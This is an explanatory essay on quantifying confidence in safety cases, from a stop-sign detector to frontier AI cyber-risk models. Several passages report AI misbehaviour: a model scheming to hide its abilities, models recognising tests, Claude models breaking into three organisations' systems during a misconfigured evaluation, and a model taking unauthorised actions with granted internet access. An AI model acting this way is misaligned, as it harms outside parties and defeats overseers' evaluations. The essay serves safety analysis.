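A harmful factor described only in words counts as zero in the calculation, however careful the description. The claim would fail if the label error rate were 0.0011 instead of 0.001, but leaving out label errors gives a result of 95, which makes the margin look comfortable. The table also shows that halving the label errors would help more than halving the miss rate, which a developer could not tell from the test result alone.

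Leaving out a safeguard has the opposite effect. The result is 225 without the monitor and 220 without the GPS check, so a claim that the evidence supports appears to fail. Kläs and colleagues also worry about this error because it could keep a useful system off the road.

A safety case that reports only the test result leaves out all four factors and gives a bound of 100. Accounting for label errors and use outside the scope would raise the bound to 250, and the safeguards would then lower it to 195. The omissions partly cancel, but the true bound is still almost twice the reported one. With cleaner labels and a better monitor, the reported bound could just as well be too high, and nobody can tell from the test result alone which way it is wrong.

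When exposure data are missing, the calculation uses whatever mix of situations the test images happen to have. If the miss rate rose here as much as it did for the delivery fleet with 30% night driving, the total would rise from 195 to about 261, even if the monitor worked as well at night as by day.

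## Scoring confidence in claims that stay in words

Assessors can give a confidence score to a claim that stays in words, such as "the labels are adequate". They score each claim that rests directly on evidence, then use rules to combine these scores into one for the top claim. Most such methods build on Bayesian networks, Dempster–Shafer theory or subjective logic.

### Three ways to write down a belief

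A Bayesian network is a diagram in which each node is a statement and each arrow shows that the probability of one statement depends on another. Assessors give each node a table of probabilities, and software recalculates the network when they change an entry. Bloomfield and Rushby build one for ordinary software testing, in which the "oracle", the procedure that decides whether an output is right, may itself be faulty. Labels serve as the oracle for the stop-sign component. In Bloomfield and Rushby's network, incorrect software passes its tests with a probability of about 33%. If testers go ahead only when the specification looks easy to test against, which makes a good oracle more likely, this falls to about 13%. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the inputs, but the example shows how a network can account for doubt about the oracle, or about labels, when assessors judge how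 much confidence a passed test justifies.

An ordinary probability divides all the weight between true and false, so an assessor who has seen no labels and one who has found half of a large sample unacceptable might both answer "50%". Dempster–Shafer theory lets an assessor leave some weight uncommitted. If the assessor puts 0.7 on "adequate", 0.1 on "inadequate" and 0.2 on "one or the other", the belief in "adequate" is 0.7 and its plausibility, which is all the weight not put on "inadequate", is 0.9.

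Subjective logic divides confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. It also uses a base rate, often 0.5, which is the probability an assessor would give the claim without any evidence.

### From 38 batches of labels to a score

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, apply subjective logic to a whole safety argument. They start from r observations that support a claim and s that oppose it:

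- belief = r / (r + s + W)
- disbelief = s / (r + s + W)
- uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

W sets how quickly uncertainty shrinks as evidence arrives, and is usually 2.

Suppose a reviewer checks 38 batches of stop-sign labels against the labelling rules and finds 37 satisfactory and one not. The belief that the labels are adequate is 37/40 = 0.925, the disbelief is 0.025 and the uncertainty is 0.05. To get a single score, the assessor multiplies the uncertainty by the base rate, here 0.5, and adds the result to the belief, which gives 0.925 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.95.

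This opinion then passes up the argument. Suppose the test result holds for German streets only if the labels are adequate and the images are representative, and that experts have also given an opinion on representativeness. For two claims that must both be true, with base rates of 0.5, the rule is

- belief = b₁b₂ + (b₁u₂ + u₁b₂) / 3
- disbelief = d₁ + d₂ − d₁d₂

The step from these claims to the conclusion may also be weak, so Herd and colleagues ask for two more opinions, one on the conclusion if the premises are true and one if they are false. In their example, the conclusion gets a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 if the premises are true, and complete disbelief if they are false. Belief in the conclusion is then 0.95 times belief in the premises, and disbelief is unchanged.

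| Claim | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels are adequate | 0.925 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| The images are representative | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Both are true | 0.784 | 0.123 | 0.093 |
| The test result holds for German streets | 0.745 | 0.123 | 0.133 |

The rule for combining claims assumes that the opinions rest on separate evidence. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that this is often untrue, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset, and leave the problem to later work. The same problem would affect this example if one reviewer judged both the labels and the mix of images from the same 38 batches.

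### Belief in "used only in scope"

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that people use the car only within its intended scope. Herd and colleagues offer two ways to handle such an assumption. One is to keep it as a condition, so that the claim becomes "the test result holds, provided the car is used only in scope", and every claim further up the argument inherits the proviso. The score then leaves out doubt about scope, but readers can see from the proviso that it has been left out.

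Alternatively, assessors can fold the assumption into the score. They give one opinion on the assumption and another on the conclusion if the assumption is false, then combine both with their original opinion on the conclusion. Suppose they have a belief of 0.9 and a disbelief of 0.1 that the car stays in scope, and completely disbelieve the conclusion if it doesn't. Belief in the conclusion falls from 0.745 to 0.67, and disbelief rises from 0.12 to 0.21. They then mark the assumption as used, so that nobody lowers the score for it again higher up in the argument.

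The wording of the assumption matters a lot. If fleet records show that 1 stop sign in 2,000 is abroad, "used only in scope" is false, and an assessor who takes it literally must reduce belief in the conclusion to zero. In the failure calculation, the same records only lower the limit for the test from 0.002 to 0.0015. Most assessors would probably read "only" as "nearly always", but they may disagree on what that means. Rewording the claim as "at most 1 stop sign in 2,000 is outside the scope" solves this by putting a model term in the claim.

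### Scores that change while the car is in use

A score can also change after release. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, attach a safety performance indicator to a claim. The indicator is a measurement with a threshold, which each observation either respects or violates. After every window of observations, the method adds the new counts to the old ones. If there were violations, it also moves some of the belief directly to disbelief.

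Suppose the opinion on scope rests on 37 journeys inside the scope and one outside, and the window is ten journeys. If all ten stay inside, belief rises from 0.925 to 0.94. If three of the ten go outside, counting alone would lower belief to 0.88. The disbelief from that window is 3/12 = 0.25, and if the penalty removes the same share of the 0.88, belief falls to 0.66.

Herd and Heinemann chose this imbalance because a violation calls for a quick response, while a period without violations is only weak evidence of safety. The score therefore no longer follows the ordinary rules for updating probabilities and is better understood as an alarm level.

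They demonstrated the method in a simulation with a detector for traffic cones at roadworks. A frame counted as a violation if the detector missed at least half of the cones within a set distance. Missed cones can be counted in the simulation because the position of every cone is known. A real car can't count the cones it has missed, so on the road the indicator would have to use something the car can observe, such as its position.

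### NASA's attempt to reproduce the methods

In a 2016 report for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway examined 12 scoring techniques from 15 papers. Five techniques used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or its relatives, and one used weighted averages. A journal version of the report followed in 2017.

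Graydon and Holloway began by recalculating the published examples. They list ten as reproduced, though not always easily. One required finding missing inputs by trial and error, another required the inventors' software, and a third contained a wrong value, which its authors confirmed. The papers on the other two techniques contained no example they could recalculate. Graydon and Holloway then altered the examples, keeping the original rules and similar inputs, and found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques.

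One of these counterexamples concerns a subjective logic technique that Duan and others proposed in 2015. The top claim is that an airport X-ray scanner can't give anyone too much radiation. One branch of the argument says that the software works as intended, and another that a timer interlock works. Graydon and Holloway left the interlock branch alone and made the evidence about the software contradictory:

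1. Formal verification, a mathematical proof about the program, gives a belief of 0.95 that the software is correct and an uncertainty of 0.05.
2. A unit test fails, which gives a disbelief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05.
3. The technique's rule for merging evidence turns these into a belief of 0.49, a disbelief of 0.49 and an uncertainty of 0.03.
4. The interlock branch has a belief of 0.81. The original example joins the branches with "or", so belief in the top claim is 0.49 + 0.81 − 0.49 × 0.81 = 0.90.

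The score was 0.94 before the change, so a failed test of safety software hardly affects it. Adding a code inspection that finds nothing, with a belief of only 0.6, raises the reduced score to 0.91. Graydon and Holloway worry that someone could use such a score to justify not investigating the failure.

Much of this is due to the word "or", which means that either branch is enough. Under Herd and colleagues' rule for claims that must all be true, belief would start at 0.60 and fall to 0.41. Replacing "or" with "and" therefore changes the score far more than the failed test did.

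Another of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples shows that the score depends on how someone divides the hazards, but the effect is much smaller than they report. An argument covers 21 hazards, and the evidence for one of them is worthless. Belief in safety, an average over the hazards, falls only from 0.801 to 0.765. Graydon and Holloway then merge 19 of the well-supported hazards into one and report that belief falls to 0.079. They seem to have divided by 21 although only three hazards were left. Dividing by three gives 0.555.

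Only two of the techniques had any empirical support. For one, an experiment used 31 students' answers both to set up the technique and to check it. For the other, 13 of 21 safety experts surveyed after a presentation agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate. Graydon and Holloway concluded that nothing yet justified relying on any of these techniques to decide which critical systems to deploy. They didn't claim that the underlying theories were wrong. They wanted to know whether different assessors reach similar scores, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents.

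### Soundness first, then a rule that fits

Bloomfield and Rushby published a reply in December 2025. In their approach, assessors first decide without scores whether the argument is sound, meaning that the evidence supports the claims, each step follows, and no serious objection is unanswered. They then calculate confidence only if the argument passes. The scanner argument would not be scored until engineers had explained the failed test.

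They also choose the rule for each step according to how its subclaims relate to each other. The table shows the results of applying their rules to three subclaims with confidence scores of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80.

| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Confidence in the claim above |
|---|---|---|
| Each independently addresses the same doubts | Multiply the doubts | 0.997 |
| One covers everything the others cover | Take the highest score | 0.90 |
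| Each covers a separate part of the doubts | Average, weighted 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.865 |
| Each builds on the one before | Multiply conditional scores (0.90, 0.89, 0.95) | 0.761 |
| All are needed and independent | Multiply the scores | 0.612 |
| All are needed, relation unknown | Add up the doubts | 0.55 |

The last two rows show the rules Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend for every step. They now admit that these rules gave very low confidence in the top claim, whatever the shape of the argument, and were of limited use. With 30 subclaims at 0.95 each, multiplying the scores gives 0.21, and adding up the doubts leaves no confidence.

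The old rules are still right for some steps, such as the one that combines the three requirements on test data. If the scores are 0.95 for unseen, 0.80 for representative and 0.95 for correctly labelled, the probability that all three are true can't be higher than 0.80. Multiplying the scores gives 0.72, and adding up the doubts gives 0.70. An assessor who regards the three as separate parts of the doubt would average the scores and get 0.90, which is too high.

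At each step, Bloomfield and Rushby also multiply by confidence in the sideclaim, the condition that makes the step valid. This deals with another NASA counterexample, in which confidence that the list of hazards was complete dropped from 99.9% to 0.1% while confidence in safety fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%. If confidence in the treatment of the listed hazards is 90%, multiplying gives 89.9% and 0.09%. (Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the 0.1% as 0.01%, which makes no difference to the argument.)

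Multiplying by confidence in the sideclaim can make the result too low, however. Suppose two label audits give 95% and 90% confidence that the labels are adequate. If the audits are independent, multiplying the doubts gives 99.5% confidence. But if assessors are only 90% sure that the audits are independent, the result falls to 89.6%, which is less than the better audit gives alone. This happens because the rule counts neither audit as evidence if the two share a blind spot.

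In their reply, Bloomfield and Rushby address the counterexamples better than the lack of evidence. They report no experiment in which assessors reached similar scores or in which the scores predicted failures. They also propose a more modest use, in which scores supplement the judgement of soundness and help developers compare arguments or decide where more evidence is worth its cost.

### The same argument without numbers

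*Confidence assessment in safety argument structure* (Idmessaoud, Dubois and Guiochet, 2024) develops a quantitative and a purely qualitative calculus for the same kind of argument. In the quantitative calculus, logical expressions connect the evidence to the conclusion, and a formula from Dempster–Shafer theory propagates uncertainty from one to the other. Experts choose from five levels of acceptability and five levels of confidence, which the method converts into numbers.

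The qualitative calculus uses "qualitative capacities", which express belief on an ordered scale. Calculations typically take the lowest or highest level where the quantitative version would multiply or add. For example, if confidence is high for the labels and medium for representativeness, a conclusion that needs both gets medium. Assessors don't have to decide whether "high" means 0.8 or 0.95, which the evidence rarely settles. The disadvantage is that doubts don't accumulate, so an argument with ten medium claims can come out the same as an argument with one.

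In *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) rate claims only as true, false or uncertain. A claim counts as true or false only if the evidence is consistent, its interpretation is uncontroversial, and the source and method are trustworthy. They warn that probabilities can suggest more precision than the available knowledge supports.

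Hafver and colleagues give the example of a learned component that finds cracks in photographs and matches the experts' hit rate on the same images. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect the real structure, so the photographs may be a poor standard. This doubt makes the top claim uncertain, however good the test result is. The method lets assessors assume a weakly supported claim if someone can enforce it, or can detect when it becomes false and respond. A GPS check could justify an assumption about borders, but not one about redesigned signs. Hafver and colleagues haven't yet tried the method on a real safety case.

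### What scoring costs

Practitioners named extra work as the most common barrier to assessing confidence. In *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases*, Diemert and Weber (2026) estimate how much work scoring would take. They model an argument of about 350 claims and pieces of evidence, a size based on six published cases. They assume that software supplies sensible defaults and that only one reasoning step in five needs special attention.

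The estimate is 14 hours for a method that uses Bayesian networks, 26 hours for the Dempster–Shafer method of Idmessaoud and colleagues, and 13 hours for Certus, which Diemert and Weber developed themselves. In Certus, assessors use named levels of belief and write rules for combining them.

Diemert and Weber assumed five minutes for each judgement about evidence and 30 seconds for each decision about a reasoning step, rather than timing anyone, and they describe the results as rough illustrations. Judgements about evidence make up 11 of the 13 hours for Certus. The estimate for the Dempster–Shafer method is about twice as high, mainly because the method requires two judgements on each piece of evidence, each assumed to take five minutes. If the second took one minute, the total would fall from 26 hours to about 17.

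Even 26 hours of scoring is little compared with the effort of developing a car, but in about the same time one person could recheck 9,200 stop-sign images for hidden misses, at ten seconds per image. The recheck would give a number for the failure calculation, which the scores would not, although the scores would cover the whole argument.

### Why 0.95 is not a failure probability

The reviewer's score of 0.95 for "the labels are adequate" can't replace that recheck. Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula that shows what is missing. If P is the probability that an argument is correct, the overall risk is

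P × (risk if it is correct) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is not).

The score gives P but neither of the risks. Suppose "adequate" means at most 1 wrong label in 1,000. If the claim is false and the true rate is 2 in 1,000, the average label error rate is 0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.00105. If the true rate is 1 in 10, the average is 0.00595, almost three times the target for the whole component. Even with an estimate of how bad the labels could be, the formula would give an average weighted by the assessors' confidence, but the failure calculation needs an upper bound.

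A score is especially easy to mistake for a failure probability when it comes from test results. In Herd and Heinemann's test, the cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a hit rate of 95.66%. Entering these counts in the formulas of subjective logic gives a belief of 0.9558 in the claim about the detector's performance, which is the hit rate with a small correction. Herd and Heinemann then add uncertainty by hand because the quality of the dataset is unknown.

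How strongly the counts support a claim about the detector depends on the hit rate claimed. If all hit rates were equally likely beforehand, it is practically certain that the detector finds at least 90% of cones. The probability that it finds at least 95% is about 93%, and the probability that it finds at least 97% is roughly 1 in 10,000. The meaning of the 0.95 for the stop-sign labels also depends on what is claimed. It comes from the share of satisfactory batches, and nobody can convert it into a share of wrong labels without knowing how many errors a satisfactory batch may contain.

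## General-purpose AI models: the same factors without a fixed scope

The stop-sign component has one task, and its developers can name the streets where it should work. A large general-purpose model, such as the language models behind chatbots and coding agents, drafts letters, finds faults in software and explains chemistry to anyone with an account. The classical definition of a safety case, quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), refers to a "given application in a given operating environment", which such a model lacks. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers discover what such a model can do only after training, and sometimes only after release. The model's behaviour also varies with the wording of a request, and a company that builds a product on another company's model may not control when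 that model changes.

The failures are different too. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), developers' safety frameworks focus on catastrophic harm enabled by dangerous capabilities, such as a large cyberattack aided by a model. In such cases, the dangerous output may be a correct answer given to someone who will use it to cause harm.

### What becomes of the three factors

Each factor has a counterpart, but a harder one to measure.

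| Factor | Stop-sign component | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Are the test images unseen, representative and correctly labelled? | Do the test tasks show what the model could do in a real attack? |
| Scope compliance | Does the car stay on German streets? | Do people use the model with tools, data or access that the testers never tried? |
| Operational exposure | How many stop signs does the car meet, and how many at night? | How many people attempt harm, how often, and against which targets? |

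Test tasks may have leaked into training, because developers train these models on much of the public internet, which includes published tasks and their solutions. Such a leak was dangerous for the stop-sign component, but if the claim is that a model can't help attackers, a leak errs on the safe side by making the model look more capable than it is. The dangerous error is a test that fails to bring out an ability the model has. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts at a workshop also worried about models that recognise when they are being tested, and about benchmarks so easy for current models that scores no longer separate them.

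Scope is hardest to fix for agents, models that use tools and work through many steps without supervision. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices and found eight assumptions behind them, for instance that a system repeats its behaviour and that its inputs can be specified. All eight hold less well for agents. An agent that keeps a memory differs slightly from the system tested a week earlier, even if nobody has updated it. Richard and colleagues think that narrow claims with an expiry date can still be supported, but not broad ones about the whole system.

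Exposure changes because users adapt. An attacker whose request is refused can rephrase it, whereas street conditions don't change in response to a camera system's errors. Suppose a safeguard fails on 1 harmful request in 1,000. Someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and can then tell others what worked. The failure rate per request is therefore of little use without the number of attempts per person.

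Finally, the worst harms are too rare to sample. Evaluators cannot count catastrophic attacks with and without a model's help the way they can count missed signs. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) concludes that early estimates must depend heavily on expert judgement. Comparing attacks made with and without AI is getting harder even for ordinary cybercrime, since Jackson and colleagues expect those made without AI to become difficult to find.

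### A safety case for what a model cannot do

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, worked out how a developer could argue that deploying a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They used an inability argument, which says that the model would give attackers too little help to matter even without safeguards. For familiar kinds of attack, it has four steps:

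1. Experts describe ways in which the model could cause harm. In one of them, it helps a person without technical training find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure.
2. Testers choose proxy tasks for the skills involved, such as exercises in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a computer system.
3. They set a score above which the model could raise that person to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice.
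4. They run the tests, and argue that the model stayed below the score and that they brought out its full ability.

The test score is numerical, but Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative risk limit for the top-level claim because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a quantitative one reliably. They believed that connecting test scores to a numerical limit would suggest a rigour that didn't exist.

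The validity of the tests depends on a sideclaim that the proxy tasks resemble real attacks. Developers can support it with expert opinion or with experiments on people of known skill, although volunteers may lack a criminal's motivation. Goemans and colleagues also openly assume, without evidence, that the developers have considered every relevant aspect of the proxy tasks and every main reason why a test might understate the model's ability.

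They also treat scope qualitatively. An attacker may have better data for retraining the model than the testers had, or better tools to attach to it, and the suggested remedy is to set the permitted score cautiously low. Testers can't anticipate new kinds of attack, so the developer promises to watch for them and take the model offline if necessary. Taking it offline would do little if anyone can download the model's weights, since copies would remain in use.

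The template omits exposure almost entirely. It covers whether a person could do more with the model than without it, but not how many people would try. A model could therefore pass even if it let ten times as many people launch attacks they already had the skill for. Goemans and colleagues list the volume of attacks as a subject for later research.

### Putting probabilities on the template

They also suggested giving each claim a probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried this on one branch, the promise about new kinds of attack. Its claim is that at most seven days pass before the developer detects such an attack and takes the model offline. This limit allows one day for detection, five for revising the safety case and one for the shutdown.

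Each of these three claims has a sideclaim, and so does the step that joins them, so the argument needs seven probabilities. Barrett and colleagues gave the three claims illustrative probabilities of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8. These multiply to 0.43, and including the sideclaims reduces the result to 0.2. Adding up the doubts instead leaves no confidence. For this small branch to reach 95%, each of the seven probabilities would need to be about 99.3%. Barrett and colleagues doubt that anyone could justify such a figure for a forecast about people, such as whether executives would switch off a model at great cost to the company.

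Part of the difficulty comes from how the branch divides the claim. If detection took two days and the revision three, the model could still be offline within a week, but the first claim would be false. A developer could instead run drills, measure the total time, and state how often it exceeds seven days. This frequency would be a model term. Barrett and colleagues themselves suspect that including a probability in the claim might work better than scoring the claim.

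To obtain probabilities without relying on one person's opinion, Barrett and colleagues set up a panel of 50 simulated experts, played by the language model GPT-4o-mini in 40 different roles. The panel estimated a probability, saw a summary of the answers and estimated again, for up to five rounds. By the paper's measure, its answers to 100 questions from a public forecasting site were better calibrated than those of the site's users. The panel then judged eight objections that Goemans and colleagues had raised against their own template. It gave seven of them a 62% to 73% chance of being right, and a 19% chance to the eighth, that a model might scheme to hide its abilities and keep them hidden even when testers retrain it.

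If the eight objections were independent, the chance that none of them is right would be about 1 in 3,700. Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of them before release, so this figure is not an assessment of any real model. The estimates varied by only 4 to 7 percentage points over ten runs, which they count as a strength. This consistency shows that the method is repeatable, but 50 copies of one model probably make the same errors, much as annotators may all overlook the same snow-covered sign.

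Barrett and colleagues also propose a category called "contextual doubt" for conditions outside the developer's control, and compare it to a vehicle's operational design domain. They suggest monitoring these conditions after release. They found it hard to quantify confidence, but thought the attempt improved the safety case.

### Attackers, attempts, success and damage

A risk model puts the numbers inside the calculation. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, a report led by the French non-profit SaferAI, estimate the yearly damage from a type of attack as

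attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per success.

The first two terms are operational exposure. If AI raised each of the four terms by only half, the damage would be about five times as high.

Murray and colleagues built nine such models, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they first estimated the damage without AI, using crime statistics, case studies and expert review. They divided the probability of success into the steps of an attack and asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one succeeded, so the model doesn't have to assume that the steps are independent. This is better than usual practice. Jackson and colleagues say that most current risk models assume independence and rarely justify it, although a model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be related.

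Murray and colleagues then asked cybersecurity experts to estimate how each term would change if attackers had a model that could solve a given benchmark task. They approached 43 experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each term and task, an expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. With ten terms and five tasks per benchmark, a full set has 50 such answers. The experts then discussed their reasons in a workshop and answered again.

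This took so much work that the nine experts covered only one of the nine models, ransomware attacks on small companies. For the others, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated answers as five invented experts, and one human expert looked through the results for implausible values. Software then drew values at random from one expert's ranges at a time, multiplied them, and repeated this to build a distribution of yearly damage.

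### How wide the results are

In seven of the nine models, the AI available in 2025 increased the expected damage. In the ransomware model, the language model's probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences grow when the estimates are multiplied together, so the two estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten.

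The human experts' distribution was also so skewed that its mean lay above the 75th percentile. A few very high values therefore largely determine the expected damage. This is hard to avoid in a product of four terms. If each term is uncertain by a factor of two in either direction, the product is uncertain by a factor of about four when the errors are independent and 16 when they all go the same way.

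In the other two models, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, AI appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model's belief that AI tools would get in skilled attackers' way, and partly to its narrow ranges. For quantities, their method uses a distribution with a mean of

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6.

Suppose the estimate without AI runs from 1 to 200 attackers, with 10 most likely. Its mean is about 40. If the estimate with AI runs from 8 to 30, with 15 most likely, its mean is about 16. The most likely number has risen by half, but the mean has fallen by more than half, only because the second estimate has no long tail.

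Murray and colleagues leave out two other terms. They assume that attackers have unrestricted access to the model's abilities, which is equivalent to setting every safeguard's detection rate to zero, and that defenders don't improve. They say nobody should base decisions on the exact numbers yet, and recommend using them to compare risks and direct effort. A critic can still use the published figures to dispute the number of attackers separately from the damage per attack.

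### How far access would have to fall

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) accounts for how a developer releases a model by multiplying the additional damage by an "exposure scalar". The scalar is 1 for public access through the developer's servers, lower if only approved customers have access, and possibly above 1 if anyone can download the weights. The same model can therefore be acceptable under one form of release but not another.

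The calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime without AI causes about $500 billion in damage a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. To keep the additional damage below $1 billion a year, exposure would have to fall to about 1.5% of its level under public access, which implies that public access would add about $67 billion a year. If the additional damage is proportional to the damage without AI, the permitted exposure ranges from 7.5% at the low end of the interval to 0.75% at the high end.

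The interval covers only the starting figure. Anterola and colleagues chose the other values themselves, and they present the 1.5% as a target for auditors to check, not as evidence that any company achieves it. An auditor would need to know, for example, how often identity checks accept an impostor and how often misuse escapes monitoring. The $1 billion comes from a Californian law about single incidents, so the comparison with a yearly total is only rough.

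Anterola and colleagues take their evidence on ability from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. For three earlier models with no completions in 10 or 15 attempts, Anterola and colleagues give a success probability below 0.05. That is too few attempts to support the figure, because by the zero-failure formula, 10 unsuccessful attempts are consistent with a success rate of up to 26% at 95% confidence, and 15 with a rate of up to 18%. The results also depend on how much computation testers allow, and performance was still improving at the largest amount tried.

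Anterola and colleagues propose extra safeguards once the lower confidence bound on the completion rate exceeds zero, so that a single lucky run doesn't trigger them. But the bound exceeds zero after any completion, even 1 in 10 runs, so a single run can still trigger the safeguards. Requiring the bound to exceed a small positive rate would avoid this.

For biological risks they decline to give a number because the evidence is too thin. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) requires assessors to abstain if the plausible range spans more than a factor of 100 or the experts can't agree. It also notes that data on use are missing or not public for most kinds of AI harm, so assessors will often have to abstain because they can't estimate exposure.

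### What the EU Code asks for and what developers publish

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to comply with the AI Act. The Act's rules for these models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). For the most advanced models, the Code requires developers to both model and estimate "systemic" (large-scale) risks. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) often calls for methods that are at least state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk.

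Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the state of the art and that experts don't agree on it. A developer can therefore presumably comply by using a verbal rating, a risk matrix or a probability distribution, if it can defend the method. The UN rules for driverless vehicles also leave the choice between words and numbers largely to the company.

Developers mostly state their limits in words. Anterola and colleagues compare the cyber thresholds of three companies. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm "at severe scale", without a figure. OpenAI's describes what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Anthropic's framework of February 2026 has no cyber threshold. The numbers that accompany such limits are mainly test scores, like the 2 completions in 10 that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.5. These scores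 help estimate the probability of success in the chain used by Murray and colleagues, but provide little information about the other three terms.

Some evidence on attackers comes from reports of actual misuse. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in seven areas including cyberattacks and fraud. Such case studies show who attempts misuse and what they try to do, but not how many attackers remained undetected, which would be needed to estimate exposure.

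### A simulation connected to the internet

Safety tests also depend on assumptions about their surroundings, and one of these failed in 2026. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic's assessment in September covered a fourth case. According to Anthropic, the instructions had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Anthropic also concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

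A safety case for these tests would probably have stated that "the test environment is isolated". Like "the car stays in Germany", this assumption sets the probability of being out of scope to zero. When it failed, a safeguard was missing too, just as the digital map ended at the border. The models were running without the protections against cyber misuse that Anthropic builds into its released products. Leaving these out is normal in such tests, but it is reasonable only if the isolation holds.

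Any number put on the assumption would depend on what counts as an opportunity for harm. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Anthropic first searched 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access. This search found three incidents but missed a fourth, and a wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 1 in 47,000, while four in 481 million is 1 in 120 million. The rates differ by a factor of more than 2,500 because of the choice of what to count.

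Neither rate is quite what a safety case needs. One wrong setting can affect every run in the same environment, so the number of environments matters more than the number of transcripts. The search's detection rate is also uncertain, because finding three of four known cases shows only that the rate is at least about 25%, at 95% confidence.

A developer could reduce the risk more directly by running a program before each test that tries to reach an outside address and stops the test if it succeeds. Like the GPS check, this covers only a foreseen condition, but engineers can measure its detection rate by connecting an environment to the internet on purpose. It would not have helped in a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The testers had deliberately given Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's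 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

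## Choosing a treatment for each factor: words, a bound or a full model

A statement such as "the car stays in Germany" sets the chance of the car leaving to zero in the failure calculation. Such statements have other drawbacks even if nobody does the calculation. But numbers have drawbacks too, and for some factors words are safer than a figure invented to fill a gap.

### What readers take "very unlikely" to mean

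Before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American decision-makers had an assessment that gave the plan a "fair chance". Bloomfield and Rushby, who take the example from the statistician David Spiegelhalter, write that people interpreted the phrase differently and that this contributed to the failure.

Experiments have since measured how far such interpretations differ. For *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked 223 volunteers to read 13 sentences from the IPCC, the UN's panel on climate science, and give the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers had meant. The IPCC defines its phrases in a table, where "very likely" means above 90% and "very unlikely" below 10%. Even among volunteers who could open this table with a click, only 6% gave "very likely" a range entirely inside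 the official one, and 27% gave a range entirely outside it. For "very unlikely", 52% gave a range entirely outside the official one.

The result for "very unlikely" may be exaggerated, because one of its three sentences was a double negative the experimenters created by altering the original. Readers also did badly on the "very likely" sentences, which didn't have this problem.

A later study collected almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. According to Budescu's *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (2016), readers in every sample placed the phrases closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases, but even then fewer than half of the estimates were correct.

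These readers were members of the public, and safety engineers may do better. But verbal scales of this kind are too coarse for the stop-sign component. The IPCC's lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", means below 1%, and 1% is five times the target of 0.002, so two engineers could agree on the phrase and still not know whether the claim holds.

### Claims that nobody can rank or refute

Suppose a safety case states that trained staff checked the labels and that drivers rarely take the car outside its scope. If the developer can afford only one improvement, these statements don't help them choose it. With the figures used earlier, halving the label errors would lower the calculated bound by 50 unflagged misses per 100,000 stop signs, while halving the use outside the scope would lower it by only 12.

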